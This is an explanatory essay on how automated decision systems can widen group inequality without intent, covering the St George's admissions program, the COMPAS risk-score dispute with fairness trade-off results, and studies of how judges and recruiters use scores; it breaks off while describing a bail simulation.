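# How automated decision systems can reinforce inequality without anyone intending it: cases from criminal justice, health, admissions and hiring

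## How a system can widen inequality that nobody intended

An automated decision system is software that turns information about a person into a score, ranking or recommendation, which an institution uses in making a decision about that person. Judges receive risk scores for defendants, hospitals use such software to choose patients for extra care, universities use it to sort applications, and employers use it to screen résumés. Most of these systems now use machine learning. Engineers assemble a large set of past cases, the *training data*, and a program finds which details in those cases were associated with the outcome the engineers want to predict. The outcome recorded for each case is its *label*, such as a rearrest, a hospital bill or a manager's decision to hire.

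The *developer* builds the system. The *deployer* is the court, hospital, university or employer that uses it on people, and is often a different organisation. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted that a deployer may take over a system in which others have already made many of the important choices, and that the effects of those choices may appear only once the system is running.

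The past cases come from unequal societies, and critics claim that systems built on them can entrench inequality even when neither the developer nor the deployer wants that. American lawyers distinguish *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, from *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than others without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The critics' claim is mostly about disparate impact.

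### Three links in the argument

An automated decision system reinforces inequality only if three conditions are met. First, its outputs must repeat an unjustified difference between groups that was already in its data or in past human decisions. Second, those outputs must change what the deployer decides. Third, the gap between the groups must end up wider, or last longer, than it would have under the realistic alternative, which is usually the people or the paper procedure that the system replaced. The third condition distinguishes reinforcing inequality from reproducing it. The first is much easier to demonstrate, but demonstrating it does not prove the other two.

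In the *Introduction* to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that a model should be expected to reflect the disparities in its training data unless someone specifically intervenes. Reproducing a disparity does not by itself widen it. If a hiring model picks exactly the people the managers would have picked, the disfavoured group is no worse off in that round of hiring. It may be worse off over time, because managers retire or change their minds, while a model fitted to their past decisions keeps following the same pattern until someone retrains it. The disparity may also grow if the system's own decisions flow back into its training data, creating a feedback loop. A model can also narrow a disparity, and nobody can tell from the scores alone whether it has narrowed, widened or preserved it.

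A model's score may not change the decision of the person who sees it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment during the 2021–22 admissions cycle of a selective US university. They built two models from the same features and slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave more than 70% of applicants scores in different deciles. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Applicants who got the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. The finding is narrow, because every officer saw some score, so the experiment does not show what would have happened without one, and the university did not use the scores as thresholds.

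When officials depart from a score, they can narrow or widen the racial gap. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of the share of reports that workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, pass on for investigation. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% between Black and white children, but workers using their own judgement reduced it to 9%. Lee and colleagues also cite a bail reform in Kentucky, where risk scores set a recommended default. Judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which increased racial disparities in detention.

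### How bias gets into the score

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified bias by its origin in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), well before machine learning played much part in such decisions. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Pre-existing bias comes from institutions and attitudes older than the software. One of their examples was a program that accurately encoded the British Nationality Act of 1981, and so reproduced its rule that a man was the father only of his legitimate children while a woman was the mother of all of hers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, such as a screen with room for only a few of the available flights. Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind.

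In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) examined machine learning under American employment law. They went through the steps of building a model and identified five places where discrimination can enter unintentionally.

A developer must first choose what the system will predict. No personnel database has a column for "good employee", so the developer picks something measurable, such as punctuality. In a hypothetical example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, poorer people live further from the city centre, and people with an immigrant background are poorer on average. Traffic jams and late buses would make them late more often, so the system would rate them lower, even if they outperformed their colleagues at everything else.

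The labels a program learns from may record prejudice. The *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) described an employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A program that learns only from those decisions will learn to reject such graduates too. The sample can also include too few people from some groups. If an employer has few older workers, and the good ones have different credentials from the good younger ones, the model will mostly learn what good younger workers look like.

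Relying on coarse information widens inequality in a similar way. The reputation of an applicant's university is free to look up but may reveal very little about job skills. Employers who rely on it overlook capable people from groups that less often attend famous universities. They could find those people by collecting more detailed information, but that is more expensive.

The remaining route is the *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for another. Deleting the column for race or sex does not remove that information if other columns carry it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of the age at which someone started programming, which correlates with gender, so a model without a gender column can still sort by gender. An employer can also learn something real about experience from that age, so dropping every proxy is not much of a solution. Barocas and Selbst concede that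 there is no obvious way to determine how strongly a factor must correlate with group membership before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to the job to justify keeping it.

### A worked example with postcodes

Inequality can enter the score in all of these ways, but the deployer separately chooses how to use the score. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes the prediction from the decision. A model produces a prediction, Ŷ, of an unknown outcome, Y, and a decision rule, r, turns the prediction into a decision, D. A small numerical example shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

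In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 job applicants, all equally able. In the past, managers hired 30 people from A and 20 from B. Because ability is equal, nothing justifies the difference. A developer trains a model on those decisions, using data that includes each applicant's postcode but not their group. The northern postcode has 90 applicants from A and 10 from B, and the southern postcode has 10 from A and 90 from B, so postcode predicts group correctly 90% of the time.

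Assume the managers hired from each group at the same rate in both postcodes. The hiring rate was then 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.29 in the north and 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.21 in the south. These rates are the model's two scores, and they describe past hiring exactly. The average score is 0.282 for group A and 0.218 for group B, a gap of 0.064, compared with 0.10 between the managers' hiring rates for the two groups.

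Now the employer has 50 jobs and fills them from the top of the ranking. Every northerner outranks every southerner, and all 100 northerners have the same score, so the employer picks 50 of them at random. The expected hires are 45 from A and 5 from B. A member of A was one and a half times as likely as a member of B to get a job under the managers, and is nine times as likely under the cut-off. The scores only repeated the old gap, but the cut-off widened it because an eight-point difference between two averages was enough to exclude every southerner.

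Other ways of filling the same 50 jobs give quite different results.

| How the 50 jobs go out | Expected hires from A | Expected hires from B |
|---|---|---|
| Past managers | 30 | 20 |
| Highest score first | 45 | 5 |
| In proportion to score: 29 jobs to the north, 21 to the south | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Lottery among all 200 applicants | 25 | 25 |

If an employer shares out the jobs in proportion to the same biased scores, the gap narrows. An auditor who examined only the scores could not tell this employer from the one that hires 45 and 5.

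*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) derives a general version of this for scarce places. In its model, true risk is normally distributed in two groups, with equal spread and averages Δ apart. The score's accuracy, ρ, runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect ranking, and the institution selects everyone who scores above a threshold t. When places are very scarce, the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to exp(t·ρ·Δ). Scarcity raises t, so scarcity and accuracy multiply each other's effect. Greater accuracy widens the ratio because random errors in the score let some members of the lower-scoring group through, and a more accurate score lets fewer through this way.

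In the simulation, the two groups' average scores were half a standard deviation apart. With a perfect ranking and places for half the population, about 60% of the higher-scoring group and 40% of the lower-scoring group would get a place. With places for only 5%, those rates fell to 7.4% and 2.6%, and the ratio between the groups' rates rose from 1.5 to nearly 3.

Moon and colleagues found the same upward slope in records from a Toronto child welfare agency and a US cancer registry, but they added artificial noise to risk scores and simulated the selection rather than observing any agency's actual allocations. In the cancer data, Black patients had higher scores because their predicted five-year mortality was higher. If selection means quicker treatment, a large ratio in their favour may be what a hospital should aim for. A wide selection gap is wrong only if the underlying gap in scores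 is unjustified. The postcode example meets that condition by assuming equal ability, but we can rarely assume this in real cases.

They suggest adding places or using deliberate imprecision. An institution could run a lottery weighted by score, or give everyone within a band of scores equal priority and draw lots among them. A band would help only if it covered both postcodes. The northern postcode is already a band, and drawing lots within it produced 45 and 5.

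### What "nobody intended it" can mean

The employer in the example could truthfully say that nobody intended the result. That might mean that nobody wished the second group any harm, that nobody knew the harm was happening, or that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. In practice, one of these can be true when another is false. For example, a company can easily know about the harm without wishing for it.

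Evolv, a firm that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. It knew that distance can correlate with race and ethnicity in segregated cities, so it removed the factor. According to Barocas and Selbst, other companies kept using distance for the same purpose. They may not have intended to harm any group, but Evolv's decision had been widely reported, so they could hardly claim that the effect was unforeseeable.

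A company may also learn of a disparity only after its system is in use. Amazon chose the neighbourhoods for its free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, without explicitly considering race. In 2016 journalists found that in many US cities, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where the service was available. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that such a disparity does not imply that the designers intended it. Amazon may not have known about it before the investigation, but it knew about any disparity that remained afterwards.

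What a developer can reasonably foresee depends partly on what other people have already published. In 2015 Barocas and Selbst told the commissioners that developers can avoid a predicted disparate impact only if they take it into account from the outset. Someone who leaves postcode in a hiring model today, and checks nothing, has had more than a decade of warning. An employer could also deliberately choose a proxy to hide a prejudice. Barocas and Selbst were less worried about this, because discrimination in employment is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an elaborate disguise.

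### The people the system replaces

Defenders of automated decisions reasonably reply that the human process may be worse. Interviewers have prejudices too, and seldom write down their reasons. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) observes that human decision-making is so ambiguous that it is often extraordinarily hard for the legal system to determine whether anyone has discriminated. An investigator with access to a model can rerun the same application with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a manager's past decision.

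A biased system can reduce inequality if the human decisions it replaces were more biased. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite a 2002 study of lending in which automated underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that it matters whether we compare a system with real human decisions, which are sometimes discriminatory, or with imaginary decisions in a world without discrimination. Only the first comparison is relevant to whether the system made things worse.

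Software is not always fairer than people. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, across 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiters saw a list of candidates recommended by an algorithm. They could use the list, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand, or do both. Lists from hand searches alone were fairer by gender than the algorithm's recommendations alone, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more candidates.

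Two features of the study limit how far its findings generalize. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how hard the job looked or which industry it was in, so the vacancies differed between methods. The search screen also hid names, photographs, birth dates and gender to limit bias. Kaya and Bogers therefore compared the algorithm with recruiters working under these conditions, and recruiters who can see a name might do much worse.

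So the objection has no general answer, and answering it in each case takes evidence about how people decided on the same kind of applicant or patient before the software arrived. There are also realistic alternatives besides the old process. An employer who has already bought the postcode model could fill the jobs from the top of the ranking and do much worse than the managers, or share them out by score and do somewhat better.

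## A London medical school's admissions program in the 1980s

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applicants, which he and other assessors did by reading application forms and choosing whom to interview. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, this screening eliminated three-quarters of the applicants, while about 70% of those interviewed got an offer. Franglen wanted to save the assessors time and hoped to make selection more consistent by applying the same rules to everyone.

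### How the program scored applicants

Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, then wrote rules to produce similar grades and adjusted them until the match was close. In machine-learning terms, the assessors' grades were the labels. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded the applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, gave the correlation between the two sets of grades as 90–95%. IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as the share of cases in which they agreed. The school's administrators concluded that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

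Applicants filled in a standard form from the Universities Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), which handled university applications nationally. The form presumably recorded sex but had no question about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian".

The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law, later found that a non-European name alone could add 15 points to an applicant's score, where lower scores were better. Being a woman added three points on average. Together, these penalties equal the 18-point difference that Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's, had seen on the screen. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the program's operator to enter the same applicant twice. As a white man the applicant scored 19, which meant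 an interview, and as a woman who was not white, 37, which meant rejection.

The Commission estimated that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their race or sex. That is 3% of applicants, but it equals 12% of the roughly 500 interviews the school held each year. If those 60 people had done as well at interview as everyone else, they would have received about 42 offers a year. Nobody could work out what share of minority applicants lost an interview this way, because there was no record of how many had applied.

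### How two lecturers exposed it

William Evans, the junior administrator who operated the program, complained internally in 1984 that it discriminated. Collier writes that Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly so that Collier, who had worked on discrimination for years, would not hear of it. Collier knew nothing about the program then and had noticed only that each form had a handwritten number on it when he saw it at interview. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected its students, and the one reply he got did not address his concerns. The dean also told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program.

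In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open door while Evans was processing applications, and asked him to change an applicant's race and sex. When Franglen came into the room, Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop. Franglen replied, "It used to be worse". The next day Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist and fellow senior lecturer, wrote to the Commission. According to IEEE Spectrum, however, the two lecturers had heard about an internal review of the program. Collier's account is first-hand, although he published it 34 years later.

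Both men suffered professionally for what they did. Colleagues ostracised Collier and told him he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. He eventually became one, and later received a public apology. Burke never became a professor. His role as a consultant at St George's shrank, according to *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* (Gulliver, 2019).

### What the Commission found

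The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, found that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds, in breach of the Race Relations Act 1976. *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997* (McManus, 1998) describes direct discrimination as making a decision explicitly on the basis of ethnic origin, and cites St George's as an example.

St George's is an awkward example of unintended inequality because Franglen himself wrote a rule that used surname to determine race, and another that penalised applicants for the result. He may not have wished anyone harm. According to IEEE Spectrum, he assured an internal committee that the rules about names and birthplaces came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. But he knew about the rules, and Evans and his manager knew that the program discriminated.

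It is less clear what the rest of the school knew. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports the school's defence that it had no idea race was in the program and that nobody had raised the point when it reviewed the software. This is hard to reconcile with the internal review that IEEE Spectrum describes. Lowry and Macpherson report, as a major criticism of the staff, that many had no idea what the program contained and that those who did know failed to report the bias. If Collier's account is right, this criticism is unfair to Evans.

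The Commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice on the school but chose not to. The school accepted the findings, scrapped the program and tried to contact people it might have harmed. It offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. If 60 people a year missed out on an interview because of the program, the total over the four years that Collier says the school used it would be 240.

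The Commission also advised other schools that everyone who selects students using a program should find out what it contains, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. It wanted UCCA to add a question about racial origin to its form. Four days after the report came out, a minister told Parliament that the government would discuss monitoring with UCCA (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). UCCA began to monitor applicants by race in 1990. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minority applicants meant identifying them on the form.

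### The school's good record

St George's had a higher proportion of ethnic minority students than most London medical schools. Before they knew about the program, Collier and Burke surveyed the names of students taking their final examinations at 11 of these schools from 1982 to 1984. At St George's, 12% had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The Royal Free had the highest share, 14% according to Gulliver and 16% according to the Commission.

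The survey's 12% figure reflects choices made by human assessors before the program took over the first sift. A British medical degree usually takes at least five years, so these students had started by about 1979. The survey therefore can't show that the program did little harm, or that it was fairer than the human selectors at other schools.

Younge says that black and Asian students seemed well represented in every year of the school because many had entered through clearing, the round in which universities fill their remaining places after examination results come out. Clearing accounted for 37% of non-Caucasian entrants but 11% of Caucasian ones. The school had presumably passed over many of these students earlier in the year and took them once they had the grades. Enrollment figures alone would not have shown the earlier rejections.

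A school's intake also depends on who applies to it. McManus criticises the claims of the mid-1980s for assuming that minority applicants applied to every medical school in similar proportions. His data on both applicants and offers allowed a better comparison for the 1990s, after St George's had scrapped the program. The table gives his results for the London schools as the odds of an offer for white applicants divided by the odds for ethnic minority applicants, after adjusting for A-level grades and other background factors. A figure of 1 means no difference. The 1991 figures compare applicants by surname, and the later ones by the ethnic origin recorded in their applications.

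| London medical school | 1991 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University College | 2.03 | 2.63 | 2.26 |
| Charing Cross and Westminster | 1.90 | 2.31 | 2.16 |
| King's College | 1.90 | 1.81 | 2.13 |
| Guy's and St Thomas's | 1.86 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Queen Mary and Westfield | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.42 |
| Royal Free | 1.38 | 1.96 | 1.28 |
| Imperial College | 1.34 | 2.31 | 2.80 |
| St George's | 1.17 | 1.47 | 1.91 |

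St George's had the smallest gap in London in 1991 and 1996, and the second smallest in 1997. Lowry and Macpherson had been more worried than reassured by its relatively good intake, because of what it implied about the other schools, and these figures suggest they were right. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for St George's in 1991 was 0.78 to 1.77, so there may have been no gap that year. In 1997 it was 1.29 to 2.81, which means that even without the program, minority applicants were at a disadvantage there about a decade after the exposure. McManus calls this disadvantage rather than discrimination because he had no data on interviews, predicted grades or personal statements, which might explain part of the gap.

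### Was the program worse than the assessors?

The program clearly reproduced an unjustified difference and changed decisions. Admissions officers at the US university that Lee and colleagues studied could ignore the score, but at St George's the score determined who got an interview. It is much harder to tell whether the program made the difference larger or longer-lasting than it would have been if the assessors had kept screening applicants.

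Lowry and Macpherson thought that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system", because its grades matched the assessors' so closely. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the program and the assessors agreed on 95% of 2,000 applicants, they still disagreed on 100, more than the 60 who may have lost an interview each year. Those disagreements could have fallen evenly on all applicants or mostly on those with non-European names, and the overall figure does not show which. Franglen's remark that it used to be worse does not show this either, since he could have meant the assessors or an earlier version of the program.

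Even a program with the same average bias as the assessors would have treated some applicants differently, because it applied that bias consistently. Suppose one assessor in three penalised every non-European name by 45 points and the other two did not. A program that copied the average would penalise every such name by 15 points. An applicant with a non-European name who was 10 points better than the interview standard would fail with one assessor in three, but always with the program. One who was 20 points better would also fail with the prejudiced assessor, but would always pass the program. Consistency therefore hurts borderline minority applicants and helps strong ones. The total effect depends on how many there are of each, which nobody seems to have measured at St George's.

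The program may also have made the bias harder to question. IEEE Spectrum reports that many staff considered the program beyond question, so they never asked how it distinguished between applicants. It also says that Franglen, by codifying the assessors' discrimination, ensured that it would continue "in perpetuity". The penalty for a non-European name could have outlasted the assessors it came from, but the program ran the first sift for only about four years and ended because its code made the discrimination so easy to prove.

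Discrimination by people was much harder to prove. Collier had needed one application and a few minutes at a keyboard to show it in the program, but showing it in human selectors took a national study, and even then the evidence was statistical. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. After adjustment for qualifications and some other factors, ethnic minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. The disadvantage was statistically significant at 12 of the 28 schools, although it had diminished nationally since 1986. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin itself did, so human selectors were apparently reacting to names much as Franglen's program had.

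The code could expose the practice only if someone who objected could see the program at work and take the matter outside the school. Evans had known for at least two years, but his complaint produced no result. Collier's test was unusually easy because users entered race and sex directly on the screen, so he only had to change those entries. A model that has learned its weights from past decisions may have no such entries to change.

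## Risk scores for defendants: the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that American courts and corrections agencies use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. Its developer was Northpointe, now called equivant. The program gives each person several scores from 1 to 10. The disputed score estimates the risk of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

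COMPAS has no entry for race, so nobody can repeat Collier's test at St George's by changing a defendant's race and seeing whether the score changes. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, reported that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that education and employment count towards the score but kept the calculations secret. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 journal article, the company said that most of the 137 questions describe a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

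Judges and officials consult such scores when they set bail, pass sentence or decide on parole. Broward County in Florida, where ProPublica investigated COMPAS, used it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates its scores from a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. An Oregon regulation, quoted in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), lists several more tools for people under supervision, including a three-question screen called Proxy.

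Few of these tools use modern machine learning. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only one working example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that its score is close to a weighted sum of its inputs.

### ProPublica's analysis and the company's reply

In 2016 ProPublica published its method as well as its story. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the county sheriff and kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. To calculate error rates, they used the 7,214 people whom they could follow for two years.

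ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. It treated a COMPAS score of 5 or more, labeled medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, with some shares calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
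|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated white defendants low-risk far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

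Differences in age and criminal record explain part of this gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data for defendants who did not reoffend. The odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score needs to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the company showed that high-scoring defendants in both groups were about equally likely to do so. ProPublica's own figures for this likelihood, 63% and 59%, were also close. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis showed that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race.

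The disparity remains with a cutoff higher than 5, which some critics thought was too low to count as a prediction of crime. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have such a score.

ProPublica's data set also mistakenly included too many people who had reoffended, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting the data hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it shows that the flags were less reliable than they had appeared. If the error rates stay exactly the same, the share of all flagged defendants who had a new arrest falls from 61% to about 52%.

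### Why both sides could be right

The two sides divided the same wrongly flagged people by different totals. ProPublica asked what share of the people who did not reoffend had a flag. Northpointe asked what share of the people with a flag did reoffend. Chouldechova showed that the answers depend on each other through the base rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

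The formula follows from counting people. A program correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR) of the group. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1−PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1−p gives the share of those who do not reoffend that is wrongly flagged.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those the program flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the program misses 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4). In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 300 of them. Since 60% of flags are right, it must flag 500 people in all, including 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40%. In a group with a base rate of 0.4, 400 people reoffend and the program flags 240 of them. It also flags 160 of the 600 who do not reoffend, or about 27%.

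The program is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but its false positive rates differ by 13 percentage points. In Broward County the two groups' reoffending rates were 51% and 39%, so their error rates had to differ as long as a flag indicated the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

A developer can choose which imbalance to accept. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS could lower its false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping flags equally reliable, only if it missed about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. In ProPublica's figures, it missed 28%. Setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants could equalise both error rates, but flags would no longer be equally reliable, and two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.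 Chouldechova thought giving up equal reliability might be preferable in at least some cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. No method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

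A short argument shows why. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of people who do not, and suppose both are the same in each group. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so px + (1−p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1−p) × (1−x). If the two groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

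The theorem also applies to human decision-makers. A judge who estimates each defendant's risk without software faces the same conflict, although nobody can see it without a record of the estimates.

### What a gap in false positives means

Chouldechova described how unequal error rates could lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a medium or high score adds a year to a sentence and a low score adds nothing. With Broward County's false positive rates, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 0.45 extra years if they were Black and 0.23 if they were white, a difference of about 11 weeks. Whether Black defendants are worse off depends on how officials use the score. If officials used it to offer help to people at high risk, Black defendants would more often get help they did not need.

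One weakness of the false positive rate as a measure of bias is that it depends on who is in the group as well as on how the program scores them. In the example above, the group with the higher base rate had a false positive rate of 40%. If the police arrested another 500 of its members who posed no risk, and the program gave them all low scores, the rate would fall to 20%. It would fall even though the original scores were unchanged and the police had treated the group worse.

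A gap in false positive rates is a good reason to examine a system, but it cannot by itself show that the scores are wrong. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly thinks that error rates are meaningful, but that all such measures are at best diagnostics and developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

### Rearrest as a label

Both sides relied on arrest records, which do not show who reoffended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest had probably committed another crime. Some of those with a new arrest may also have been innocent. If police catch offenders from one group more often, perhaps because they patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily, the base rates in the data will differ even when the groups behave the same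 way.

Suppose that 60% of each group reoffends, but police arrest five-sixths of the reoffenders in one group and two-thirds in the other. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 40%, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that everyone newly arrested did reoffend, and that a reoffender's chance of arrest does not depend on the score.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
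| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 72% | 90% |
| False positive rate, using arrests | 40% | 27% |
| False positive rate, using actual reoffending | 35% | 10% |

In this case Northpointe's defence would fail, because a flag would mean the same chance of arrest in both groups but a much lower chance of reoffending in the heavily policed one. ProPublica's complaint would be stronger than its figures suggested, since the true gap in false positive rates would be 25 points rather than the measured 13. If police were instead more likely to catch white reoffenders, the error would run the other way. Nobody can tell from the Broward County data alone how much of the 12-point difference in base rates reflects behaviour and how much reflects policing.

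Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend placing more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on the police, such as whether a defendant came to court. COMPAS has a separate score for that, which ProPublica did not analyse. Missed court dates are also more relevant to bail decisions, because the court needs the defendant to return for trial. The two-year window for new offences can extend well beyond the trial.

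### What judges do with the scores

ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests but did not measure how the scores changed decisions in Broward County. Its figures therefore cannot show whether Black defendants fared worse with COMPAS than they would have if judges had decided alone. Studies of other tools have come closer to answering that question.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores to use when sentencing people convicted of non-violent felonies, so that low-risk offenders could avoid jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail or prison. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores clearly influenced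 judges, although judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people who qualified. Overall, the policy did not change the incarceration rate, and there was no robust evidence that it reduced reoffending.

Black defendants in Virginia had substantially higher scores than other defendants. But Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool increased racial disparities across the state, because judges already gave Black defendants harsher sentences without it. Their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in sentence length.

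In the courts where a low score influenced judges most, however, racial disparities rose compared with judges' decisions before the tool. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores. The rest came from judges, who were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score. This is direct evidence of a risk score reinforcing inequality, although it comes from a subset of courts and the effect depended partly on judges' discretion.

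Judges in Virginia also used their discretion to protect young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so it raises the risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After judges began using the tool, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

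In the Kentucky bail reform described earlier, which the economist Alex Albright studied, judges' discretion worked against Black defendants.

### The case for letting an algorithm decide

The most optimistic evidence comes from a simulation of bail decisions that Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors published in 2018. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear or commit a new offence, then compared its choices with those of real judges.

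The researchers' main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tested a range of assumptions.

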